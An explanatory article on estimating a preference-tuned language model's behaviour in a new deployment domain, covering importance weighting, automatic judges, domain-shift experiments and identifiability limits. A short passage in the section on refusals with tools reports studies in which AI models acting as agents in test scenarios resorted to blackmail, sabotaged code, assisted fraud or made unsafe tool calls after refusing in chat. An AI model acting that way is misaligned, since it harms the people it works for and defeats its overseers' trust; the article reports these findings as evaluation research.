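# Estimating an aligned model's behaviour in a new deployment domain before collecting labels

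## What is being estimated, and from which data

Organisations that deploy a language model often have human ratings of its answers from one setting (the *source domain*) and want to know how well it will do in another (the *target domain*). For example, a company may have a thousand rated conversations from a general chat service and plan to offer the same assistant to people with legal questions, where nobody has rated an answer yet. To estimate the model's behaviour in the target domain before anyone collects new ratings, the evaluator can use the old ratings, any unrated questions from the target domain, and automatic scoring by other models. Many of the methods come from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the performance of one decision rule from data that a different rule produced. A *label* is the trusted verdict on an answer, such as a human rating, a preference between two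 answers or a confirmed violation of a rule.

The models are "aligned" in the narrow sense that their developers have tuned them on human preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and use these to fit a second model, the reward model, that predicts human preference. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. A common alternative, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model (*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, 2026). Preference tuning is now one of several training stages, alongside training on tasks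 whose answers a program can check. Because the comparisons come from particular prompts and raters, good ratings in one domain don't guarantee good ratings in another.

### The value of a model

Write x for a prompt, a for a response and y for its label, with y = 1 if the response is acceptable and y = 0 if it is not. Let q(x) be the share of target-domain traffic that consists of prompt x. The *model under test* is the tuned model whose behaviour is in question, and π(a | x) is the probability that it answers x with a. Finally, let m(x, a) be the average label that people would give to that response. The *value* of the model is then

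$$V(\pi) = \sum_x q(x) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, m(x,a).$$

The inner sum averages over the answers the model might write to one prompt, and the outer sum averages over prompts, weighted by how often target users send them. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses the same double average for language models, but there the prompts stay the same and only the model changes. If y marks a violation instead of an acceptable answer, the value is a rate of bad behaviour. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) treats a model's failure rate this way, with an expensive expert verdict as the truth.

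The prompts in the formula are those future users will send, a wider population than any fixed set of test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. NIST's announcement of the guide, *New Report*, shows wider margins of error for generalized accuracy, because the choice of questions adds random variation. Even generalized accuracy concerns only questions similar to those in the test, and users in a new domain may send different ones.

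Suppose an assistant will be deployed in a legal-advice service, and we have 1,000 rated conversations from general chat in which it wrote all the answers. There are three kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Share of source | Share of target | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 70% | 20% | 90% |
| Drafting | 25% | 30% | 80% |
| Multi-step advice | 5% | 50% | 60% |

The average label in the source data is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.86. If the assistant does as well on each kind of request in the legal service as it did in general chat, the average there is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.72. The share of unacceptable answers would rise from about one in seven to more than one in four, even though the assistant has not changed. The calculation multiplies the success rate on each kind of request by that kind's share of the target, then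 adds the results. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) applies it to public leaderboards under the name direct standardization.

An estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance, and the example has both. *Bias* is error that persists however much data of the same kind the evaluator collects. *Variance* is the scatter of an estimate from one sample to the next, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses this scatter as a range, calculated by a method that captures the quantity being estimated in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. With 1,000 ratings, the interval around the source average runs from roughly 0.84 to 0.88. As an estimate of performance in the legal service, that average has a bias of 0.14, so the true value lies far outside the interval. Another 10,000 ratings from general chat would narrow the interval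 around 0.86 but leave the bias unchanged.

Reweighting by kind of request removes the bias if the rates carry over, but it makes the estimate less precise. Half of the weight in the new estimate comes from the 50 source conversations that involved multi-step advice, and the interval around 0.72 runs from about 0.65 to 0.79, more than three times as wide as before reweighting.

The same tension arises in automatic scoring, where a *judge* (a language model or reward model) scores responses in place of a human. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that systematically favours long responses, with no human labels to check it against. Scoring more examples then makes the estimate of the judge's ratings more precise without bringing it closer to users' opinions. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has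 high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias.

### What can change between source and target

For each rated conversation in the source data, a user sent a prompt, a model wrote a response and a person labelled it. Any of these steps can differ in the target domain.

The mix of prompts may change, as it does in the example. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) distinguishes the target mix, which defines the quantity being estimated, from the sampling mix, which determines only where the observations come from. An unrepresentative sample is therefore not a problem in itself, as long as the evaluator knows how its mix differs from the target mix.

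The model may change too. The *logging model*, which wrote the rated responses, is often an older version of the model under test, because human labelling lags behind development. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls a change in the decision rule alone (here, the model) "policy shift" and a change in both the rule and the incoming cases "general covariate shift". Standard off-policy evaluation deals with policy shift, but moving to a new domain with a new model is a general covariate shift.

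For these two changes there is a common correction. Let p(x) be the share of prompt x in the source and π₀ the logging model. The *importance weight* of a rated conversation is how much likelier it is under the target than under the source:

$$w(x,a) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \times \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}.$$

The first factor is the *prompt weight* and the second the *response weight*. Each pair of prompt and response appears in the source data with probability p(x)π₀(a | x). Multiplying by w replaces this with q(x)π(a | x), so the weighted average of the old labels estimates V(π), given assumptions about the labelling rule and about which prompts and responses the old data cover. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, use this factorisation and show that the standard estimators, which use only the response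 weight, do not converge to the correct value when the distribution of incoming cases changes. They also note that someone who controlled the old decision rule, as in a randomised trial, knows its probabilities exactly but still has to estimate the ratio q(x)/p(x) from two samples of cases. In the running example, the assistant wrote the rated answers, so the response weight is always 1 and only the prompt weight remains.

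People may also label responses by a different rule in the new domain. Reweighting the old labels can't correct for this, because it only changes how much each label counts. A lawyer may reject an answer that a general rater would pass. If lawyers accepted 40% of the multi-step answers where general raters accepted 60%, the value in the legal service would be 0.62 instead of 0.72, with the same prompts and responses. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) formalises this situation as one where source and target contain the same kinds of case but differ in each kind's share and average outcome. A predictor that has learned the source averages is then wrong on every kind whose average has changed, and each kind's contribution to the error grows with its share of the target.

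In practice the two sorts of change are hard to tell apart. Multi-step advice may mostly mean planning a holiday in general chat and contesting an eviction in the legal service. The success rate for "multi-step advice" would then fall because the mix of cases within the category has shifted, even if nobody's standards have changed. Finer categories might fix this. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied a related problem, how well a correction for a judge's scores transfers from one domain to another, across thirteen judges, eight domains and 1,176 transfers. When only the mix of cases differs, exact importance weights recover the error in the target domain. A pipeline with *estimated* weights can fail because the weights are wrong, so its failure does not prove that the relation between scores and labels has changed.

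For the same reason, the source of the labels is part of the value's definition. Huang reports that on AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for AI agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first under expert labels, while GPT-4o ranks first under labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge. An evaluator who uses the judge's scores as the labels is therefore estimating a different value. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) defines the target by human preferences and uses judge predictions only to help estimate it.

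### What the evaluator can run and observe

The evaluator's level of access determines how much of the importance weight they have to compute. Classical off-policy evaluation assumes *logs only*, meaning that the evaluator has a record of old cases, decisions and outcomes but cannot try the new rule. *Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2018) gives the standard illustration, a recommender system whose reward is a click. The log doesn't show whether a user would have clicked on an item that the old system never showed, and finding out would mean deploying the new system to real users. Reweighting the log is a way to estimate the new system's reward without deploying it.

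Language models mostly escape the restriction. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) observe in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that grading text costs much more than generating it. An evaluator who has target prompts and can run the model on them gets responses in exactly the proportions the value formula requires, and lacks only the labels. The evaluator can score those responses with a judge and average the scores without weighting the responses. The old labels are then needed only to estimate how the judge's scores relate to human verdicts. That estimate still relies on the logging model's responses, so the transfer problem is smaller but remains.

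Avoiding the response weight removes a serious difficulty. The probability of a long response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds text, so small differences between two models multiply. Xiang and colleagues note that the resulting figures can be vanishingly small, or unavailable when the model is accessed through a commercial interface. Landesberg and Narayan compared the approaches using five model configurations and 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous models. Fresh responses with a calibrated judge put 94% of pairs of configurations in the right order. Weighting the logged responses ordered 38% correctly, or 47% with stabilised weights, while guessing would give 50%. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, not from people. All five configurations answered the same prompts, so the benchmark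 provides good evidence about a change of model but none about a change of domain.

Some cases are still closer to the classical one. An agent that sends emails or moves money cannot simply be run to see what happens, and in a long conversation the user's later messages depend on the model's earlier answers.

Before a launch there may be no target prompts, so the evaluator has to state one or more possible mixes of prompt kinds. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) defines "deployment-weighted scores" for a stated profile of use, and Hait analyses designs that serve a whole set of possible targets. If the rates per kind hold, the assistant's value in the example lies between 0.60 and 0.90 for any mix. Huang calculates how far the mix must move before one system's lead over another disappears, and the same reasoning works for a threshold. Starting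 from the general-chat mix, moving 20 percentage points of traffic from short questions to multi-step advice lowers the value from 0.86 to 0.80. The legal service in the example does have target prompts, in a file of client questions. Its staff counted the 20/30/50 split from this file and can run the assistant on every question in it.

### Levels and rankings

Some decisions require an estimate of the value itself, such as whether at least 80% of answers will be acceptable. Others require only the order of two candidate models. Errors that affect all the models alike can make the estimated values unusable without changing the ranking. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, one configuration wrote deliberately poor answers, and the calibrated judge overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its corrected value was about 0.48, compared with around 0.75 for the others, and it ranked last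 with or without the correction. Under Landesberg and Narayan's procedure, the ranking is accepted but the value is not reported.

Rankings sometimes stay the same when the mix of prompts changes. Hait rescored 15 language models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, under three weightings of the subjects. The top model scored 0.797, 0.796 and 0.776, and the order of all 15 models stayed the same. But Hait notes that the three weightings were deliberately close to one another, so this is weak evidence about a move to a very different domain. By contrast, *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) reports that, in human preference data from Chatbot Arena, the estimated order of five models changed as prompts grew longer. For long prompts, the data no longer supported a definite order among several of them.

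A different mix of requests can be enough to reverse the ranking of two assistants. Suppose a second assistant gives acceptable answers to 86% of short questions, 80% of drafting requests and 70% of requests for multi-step advice. It scores 0.84 on the general-chat mix, below the first assistant's 0.86, but 0.76 on the legal mix, above the first assistant's 0.72.

The form of the labels also limits what anyone can estimate. Pairwise preferences reveal only differences between models. Avelar Menendez and colleagues note that, in the usual statistical model of such data, adding the same amount to every model's quality does not change the predicted choices. A thousand comparisons may therefore show that one assistant is better than another at legal questions without showing whether either is good enough to use. To determine that, the legal service needs labels with a fixed standard, such as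 "acceptable to a lawyer".

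## How preference-tuned models fare outside their training domain

The estimate of 0.72 for the legal service assumes that the assistant's success rates carry over from general chat. Researchers test how much performance changes between domains by tuning a model in one and scoring it in another where they can already grade answers. In these experiments, some models' scores fall by more than half, some barely fall, and a few rise.

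### Three changes of domain

The broadest comparison is by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They started from two openly available base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and studied three pairs of domains:

- from summaries of informal Reddit posts to summaries of news articles
- from questions on a Reddit forum for engineers to questions on one for cooks
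- from harmful requests about cybercrime to harmful requests about violence and physical harm

Most of the models first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then through one of five kinds of preference tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), KTO and ORPO use a fixed set of preference data. KTO needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each answer, and ORPO combines imitation and preference learning in one training objective. PPO and GRPO use reinforcement learning, so they train on new answers that the model generates.

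For summaries and forum questions, the score is a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a judge (GPT-5-nano) picks the model's answer over a human-written reference. The table gives Karouzos and colleagues' win rates, rounded to whole numbers, in the source and target domains for models tuned only on source data.

| Tuning on source data | Llama, Reddit → news | OLMo, Reddit → news | Llama, engineering → cooking |
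|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45 → 16 | 42 → 39 | 55 → 61 |
| SFT only | 60 → 36 | 43 → 39 | 61 → 60 |
| SFT, then DPO | 90 → 58 | 41 → 42 | 61 → 61 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81 → 51 | 41 → 40 | 61 → 59 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61 → 35 | 67 → 54 | 54 → 58 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44 → 60 | 48 → 42 | 55 → 58 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 63 → 59 | 51 → 43 | 55 → 62 |

With DPO, Llama scores 32 points lower on news than on the Reddit posts it trained on. Without the supervised stage, the drop is 47 points, from 85 to 38. With PPO, Llama scores 15 points higher on news than on Reddit posts. OLMo, trained with the same DPO procedure and data, scores almost the same on both, but its Reddit score is low. When OLMo's supervised stage also included news articles, DPO on Reddit preferences raised its Reddit score to 88 and its news score to 67, a gap of 21 points. On the forum questions, nearly every gap is at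 most eight points in either direction, whatever the method.

The supervised data matter as much as the preference method. Adding news articles to Llama's supervised stage cut its gap from 23.5 points to 4, while its source score hardly changed (60 to 62). The order of training also matters. Llama scored 67 on Reddit and 56 on news after supervised training on news first and Reddit second, but 61 and 35 when the order was reversed. An evaluator with only the Reddit scores would see a 6-point difference between these two models and miss the 21-point difference on news.

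Safety scores, which come from an automatic moderation model, also depend on the base model. Before tuning, Llama scored 38 on cybercrime requests and 33 on violent requests, while OLMo scored 36 on cybercrime and 48 on violence. After supervised training on good answers to cybercrime requests, scores on violent requests were only 39 to 42. Applying KTO directly to OLMo produced much higher scores, 75 on cybercrime and 76 on violence.

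### An earlier result on the same pair of domains

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, had already tested the move from Reddit to news, using the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and GPT-4 as the judge. They compared supervised fine-tuning, PPO and "best of 16", where a reward model picks the best of sixteen answers from the supervised model. All three methods did worse on news, by about the same amount. Karouzos and colleagues, with a newer Llama, found a drop of 23.5 points for supervised fine-tuning and a gain of 15 for PPO. The two studies used the same datasets and algorithm, but the differences in base model, judge and training settings were enough to change the pattern.

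The reversed gap may not be evidence in PPO's favour either, because a small or negative gap can come from a poor source score as well as from a good target score. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to forgetting, since Llama's Reddit score fell from 60 to 44 during PPO training.

Kirk and colleagues also tested instruction following. All three methods had similar gaps on a test set that differed moderately from the training data, but PPO generalised much better than supervised fine-tuning to harder instructions with several dependent steps. This result supported a common view that reinforcement learning generalises while supervised training memorises. Later work places more emphasis on the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks once the training prompts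 varied and the examples included step-by-step reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model of training, that supervised tuning has a small error on a new mix of problems if the training data gave enough weight to the solution methods that the mix requires. An evaluator can therefore infer little from the tuning method without some knowledge of what the training data covered.

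### Pseudo-labels and the loss of diversity

Karouzos and colleagues also tried to close the gap without human labels from the target domain. In their version of *pseudo-labelling*, a larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B, writes answers to target prompts, and training treats each answer as better than the original human one. With DPO, this raised the smaller Llama's news score from 58 to 78.5. To test whether the gain came from the teacher's skill or the domain of the prompts, they repeated the procedure with Reddit posts, and the news score reached only 63. Most of the benefit therefore came from the target prompts. A tenth of the pseudo-labels worked about as well as the full set.

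Nearly all the versions of Llama trained on pseudo-labels scored above 95 on safety in the target domain. OLMo also reached 96 after supervised training on pseudo-labels, but fell to 63 after a further round of DPO on the same kind of data.

Preference tuning also made the summaries less varied, especially when it used pseudo-labels. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical. Llama scored 0.46 after supervised training on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit and 0.07 after DPO on pseudo-labels. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled summaries followed a stock template that opens with "The article discusses", close to the teacher's rate, compared with about 0.2% of the human references. The judge did not mark summaries down for this lack of variety because each was fluent on its own.

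These win rates are also somewhat circular. In a check of 200 pairs, the judge, GPT-5-nano, rated the teacher's answer above the human reference about 97% of the time. A model that learns to imitate the teacher will therefore score well with this judge, whether or not human readers would prefer its answers.

Preference tuning reduces diversity even without a teacher. Kirk and colleagues found that PPO made a model's summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning than supervised fine-tuning did, though no more alike in logical content. Strengthening the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to its starting point lowered diversity further. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports a similar narrowing after reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, so the effect isn't confined to tuning on human preferences. This narrowing is one cause of poor overlap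 when evaluating from logs, because one model's answers may include few of those another model would give.

### How much the win rates can bear

Karouzos and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators only on the forum questions, using 60 items and three annotators per domain. Individual annotators agreed with the judge 62% to 80% of the time, and with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. With 60 items, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The annotators needed no expertise in either subject.

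Part of the apparent stability on forum questions comes from how the judge scored answers. Models tuned on engineering answers tended to answer cooking questions in terms of managing heat and fat, and the standard judge rated these answers as helpful. When the researchers instructed the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the source-only models lost 3 to 4 points and the model with DPO on pseudo-labels gained 3.5. This is a small example of a change in the labelling rule, like the lawyers' stricter standard in the legal service.

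A win rate also depends on the quality of the reference texts. Reddit users wrote the references in one domain and news organisations wrote them in the other, so some of the gap in win rates may reflect that difference. Each experiment tested transfer in one direction only, in English, on models that are small by current standards. The exact gaps are therefore weak evidence of how a large commercial model would perform. The finding that gaps vary so much between models with similar training is more likely to apply to larger models, and the evidence on safety, some of it from much larger models, supports it.

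### Refusals in other languages and with tools

Developers do much of their safety training in English. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran controlled DPO experiments with data in 12 European languages. Training in English alone did not make models safe in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm, but training on several languages improved safety. How far the improvement spreads to other languages depends on the method. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested ten languages after training on four. The method it proposes carried over to languages with little training data, while other methods left safety inadequate in Swahili and Javanese.

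*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible reason. Prompts in low-resource languages connected only weakly to the models' representations of harm learned in English. This evidence is correlational. The connection was similarly weak for translated prompts and for prompts adapted to the local culture, which suggests that the language itself accounts for much of the weakness.

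Giving a model tools can change its behaviour as much as changing the language. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched versions of the same harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was an ordinary chat message, and another gave the model tools, such as one for wiring money or changing a student's grade. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused similar shares of the requests in chat, 75% and 76%, but Qwen made an unsafe call on 54% of the harmful requests and Llama on 29%.

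A low rate of unsafe calls can also be misleading. Command R 7B had the lowest, at 11%, but it seldom used tools, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. When instructions encouraged tool use, its rate of unsafe calls after refusing in chat rose from 8% to 18%. Safety reminders lowered the same rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

The tool versions named particular tools and the chat versions did not, so the wording of the requests changed along with the setting. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used identical prompts in both settings and still found more violations when tools were available. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the effect in six frontier models across six regulated domains, so it is not limited to small open models. In that study, rewording the system prompt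 (the operator's standing instructions) moved the results by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models used ordinary chat, and that it did not prevent serious misconduct, such as blackmail, when the models acted as agents in fictional test scenarios. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. A much smaller set of chats, in which a user rather than the model faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, did equally well and led to better behaviour on a broader assessment. The data that looked less like the tests thus transferred better, so the apparent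 similarity of two domains is an unreliable guide to how well behaviour will carry over.

Earlier training also affects how a model generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models generalised to different values because they had previously been trained on different documents about how they should behave. An evaluator who knows exactly which preference data a developer used may therefore still not know how the model will act elsewhere. Newer models show such failures too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents in test scenarios.

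### Why a fixed discount fails

Subtracting a standard amount from a model's source score can predict its score in a new domain badly, as the Llama summaries show. Across the six tuned models in the first column of the table, the average gap between Reddit and news scores is about 17 points. Subtracting that from each Reddit score gives predictions that miss the news score by 15 points on average, and by 32 for PPO. Reducing each score by a fixed percentage does little better, with an average miss of 14 points. Ignoring the Reddit scores and predicting the average news score of 50 for every model would miss by only 9.

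Six models is a small sample, and PPO is an unusual case. If PPO is excluded and the discount is recalculated from the other five models, its predictions are off by about 8 points on average. That is slightly better than the 10 points from ignoring the source scores, but it still underestimates GRPO by 19. A single discount can't fit SFT, ORPO and GRPO, which scored 60, 61 and 63 on Reddit but 36, 35 and 59 on news.

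The discount also doesn't transfer to other cases. The average gap is 5 points for the tuned OLMo models on the same task and −2 points for the tuned Llama models on forum questions. Results like these show that a score of 0.86 in general chat might be far off for the legal service, but they don't give the size of the error or even its direction. To estimate those, the evaluator has to look at the prompts the legal service receives and how this assistant responds to them.

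## What must be assumed when the new domain has no labels

The legal service has its clients' questions and can run the assistant on all of them, but it has no verdicts on the answers. Any estimate therefore has to use verdicts from general chat, and two assumptions justify this.

One assumption is that both domains have *the same labelling rule*, meaning that a given response to a given prompt receives the same average label in each. If m_S(x, a) and m_T(x, a) are the average labels for response a to prompt x in the source and target, then m_S(x, a) = m_T(x, a) for every pair of prompt and response that can occur in the target. The other assumption is *overlap*, meaning that every such pair can also occur in the source data. Formally, p(x)π₀(a | x) > 0 wherever q(x)π(a | x) > 0.

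The value then follows in three lines:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{x,a} q(x)\,\pi(a \mid x)\, m_T(x,a)$$

$$= \sum_{x,a} q(x)\,\pi(a \mid x)\, m_S(x,a)$$

$$= \sum_{x,a} p(x)\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\, w(x,a)\, m_S(x,a).$$

The first line defines the value in the target domain. The second replaces lawyers' verdicts with general raters' verdicts, assuming both groups follow the same labelling rule. The third multiplies and divides by p(x)π₀(a | x), which overlap guarantees is nonzero wherever the target probability is nonzero.

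The second line suggests fitting a model to the source labels and using it to predict the labels of the assistant's answers to target prompts. The third line is importance weighting, and doubly robust estimators combine the two methods. In the running example, the second line is the sum that gave 0.72 earlier. In the third line, the weights on short questions, drafting and multi-step advice are 0.29, 1.2 and 10, and the weighted average of the source labels is again 0.72. The argument treats all the probabilities as known, so it shows what could be learned from unlimited data and leaves out sampling error.

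### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose lawyers in world A judge answers exactly as general raters do, so the value is 0.72. In world B, they are stricter about multi-step advice, as in the earlier example, and the value is 0.62.

The evaluator has the same data in both worlds: the rated conversations, the client questions, the assistant's answers and any scores an automatic judge gives those answers. Any calculation on these data therefore returns the same number in both. An estimate of 0.72 is wrong by 0.10 in world B, and an estimate of 0.67 is wrong by 0.05 in each world. More ratings from general chat, more client questions or a better judge would not help the evaluator tell the worlds apart. Instructing the judge to apply a lawyer's standard doesn't help either, unless the evaluator assumes that the judge's scores then match what lawyers would decide.

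The data would look the same even in a more extreme case than World B, in which lawyers reject everything and the value is 0. Without labels from the target domain, the evaluator can narrow the range only by assuming something about the lawyers. For example, if their acceptance rate on each kind of request is within 10 percentage points of the general raters' rate, the value is between 0.62 and 0.82. A hundred verdicts from lawyers on multi-step answers would give their acceptance rate on those answers with a margin of error of about 10 points, which is enough to tell 60% from 40% in most samples.

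Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this result for classifiers. Even an evaluator who knows the source data perfectly and exactly how often each input occurs in the target cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there unless the assumptions leave only one possible labelling rule for the target. The proof takes two labelling rules that disagree on some inputs and constructs a classifier that matches one of them on those inputs, so its accuracy depends on which rule is true. For a particular model, the disagreements may cancel out. For example, the assistant's value would still be 0.72 if lawyers accepted 54% of multi-step answers and 90% of drafts.

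The same paper shows that estimates without target labels can still work well. Its method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on the source, then uses the share of target examples above the same threshold as the predicted accuracy in the target. On LIVING-17, a set of images of living things, the prediction was off by an average of about 4 percentage points when the target contained the same subgroups as the training data, and about 11 points when it contained new ones. The method has no guarantee for new subgroups, and small errors on familiar subgroups do not rule out larger errors on new ones.

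### When the labelling rule is the same but the texts differ

Even when the source and target share a labelling rule, a predictor that does well on the source can fail on the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), which studies how to learn a good predictor for a target without labels, gives an example where the inputs are closely spaced points on a line. The source contains only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only even-numbered points, all labelled 1. No point has two labels, so both domains obey the same labelling rule. The two sets of points are also almost indistinguishable by the paper's distance measure. Yet the best simple predictor for the source is wrong on nearly all of the target.

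This example has no overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the missing points a tiny probability would restore it without changing the outcome. They prove that, even with a shared labelling rule, success isn't guaranteed unless the two domains have similar inputs and some single predictor does well in both. Once both conditions hold, the shared labelling rule adds nothing. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* similarly concludes that, with a shared labelling rule, guarantees require strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large samples.

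These theorems are about learning a predictor rather than estimating a model's value, but the same difficulty arises in both tasks. Few prompts appear word for word in both general chat and the legal service, so the two sets of questions are like the odd and even points. To use old labels, an estimator has to treat some different texts as alike, for instance by putting them in the same category. The evaluator must then assume that texts treated as alike receive the same labels on average in both domains.

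### Changes in prompts, label frequencies and labelling rules

*Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of inputs while the labelling rule stays the same. Importance weighting corrects for it, but the mix can also appear to change for other reasons. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music streaming service. Recorded activity may fall because customers listen less, or because a database fault records active customers as inactive. The researchers simulated both cases and used importance weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. When customers' behaviour had changed, the estimate was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 if the score was assumed not to have changed. When the database was at fault, the weighted estimate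 was off by 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming no change.

The legal service could have the same problem. Suppose its web form drops attachments. If a client asks "Is this letter valid?" and attaches an eviction notice, the file will contain only the short question. The weighted estimate would give the answer a 90% chance of being acceptable, though a lawyer who had read the notice might well reject it.

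Under *label shift*, the frequency of acceptable answers changes, but acceptable answers as a group look the same as before, and so do unacceptable ones. Assuming this can give a very different estimate from the same data. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to correct a judge's pass rate and shows that each depends on a different quantity staying constant.

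For example, suppose 86% of answers in general chat are acceptable, and a judge passes 90% of the acceptable answers and fails 70% of the unacceptable ones. The judge therefore passes 81.6% of all general chat answers. In the legal service, it passes 66%. The table gives the resulting estimates.

| What stays constant between domains | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| The judge's error rates on acceptable and on unacceptable answers | 0.60 |
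| The average difference between human labels and the judge's verdicts | 0.70 |
| The chance that an answer is acceptable, given the judge's verdict | 0.78 |

Lee and colleagues prefer to assume constant error rates, because evaluators use the same judge with the same instructions in both domains. In their simulations, only the estimator based on that assumption stayed unbiased when the frequency of correct answers changed. But the simulations held the judge's error rates fixed by design. If the judge overlooks more mistakes in multi-step advice than in short answers, its overall error rates change when the legal service sends more requests for multi-step advice, and the table's first row is then wrong too.

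The labelling rule can change even if the raters don't. Suppose the assistant tells tenants that they have 30 days to respond to a notice, and the legislature shortens the period to 14. The same response to the same prompt, rated under the same instructions, now has a different correct label. *Concept shift* is the usual name for such a change. If the evaluator also records the date, however, the rule is constant, because the correct label for a given prompt, response and date never changed. The problem is then a lack of overlap, since all the old ratings predate the reform. Whether the labelling rule has changed therefore depends on which variables the evaluator takes into account.

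### Omitted variables

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply this idea to language models. They assume that the labelling rule is constant given the full text and all relevant facts outside it. An estimator has neither. It works from a numerical representation of the text, such as word counts or the internal values of a neural network, and that representation leaves out two sorts of information:

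- facts outside the text, such as who wrote it or who labelled it
- content that a human reader would notice but the representation doesn't preserve, such as a flaw in a chain of reasoning

If the representation omits a variable that affects the labels and differs between source and target, the estimate is biased. Standard corrections, including doubly robust ones, adjust only for differences that the representation preserves. A doubly robust correction protects against a mistake in one of its two fitted models, but here both models lack the omitted variable.

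The size of the bias has a known limit. Lin and colleagues adapted it from Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, who derived a general formula for omitted variables in causal studies. For an estimate based on the representation alone,

$$|\text{bias}| \le |\rho|\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu.$$

The table explains the terms. Its last column uses the legal service, with the kind of request as the whole representation.

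| Term | Meaning | Legal service |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error (root mean square) in predicting source labels from the representation | 0.34 |
| ν | Root mean square of the importance weights based on the representation; 1 if the domains look identical | 2.33 |
| C_Y | Its square is the share of the remaining label variation that the omitted variables explain | Unknown, from 0 to 1 |
| C_D | Its square is the proportional increase in ν² from including the omitted variables in the weights | Unknown, 0 or more |
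| ρ | Correlation between the omitted variables' effects on the predicted label and on the weight | Unknown, from −1 to 1 |

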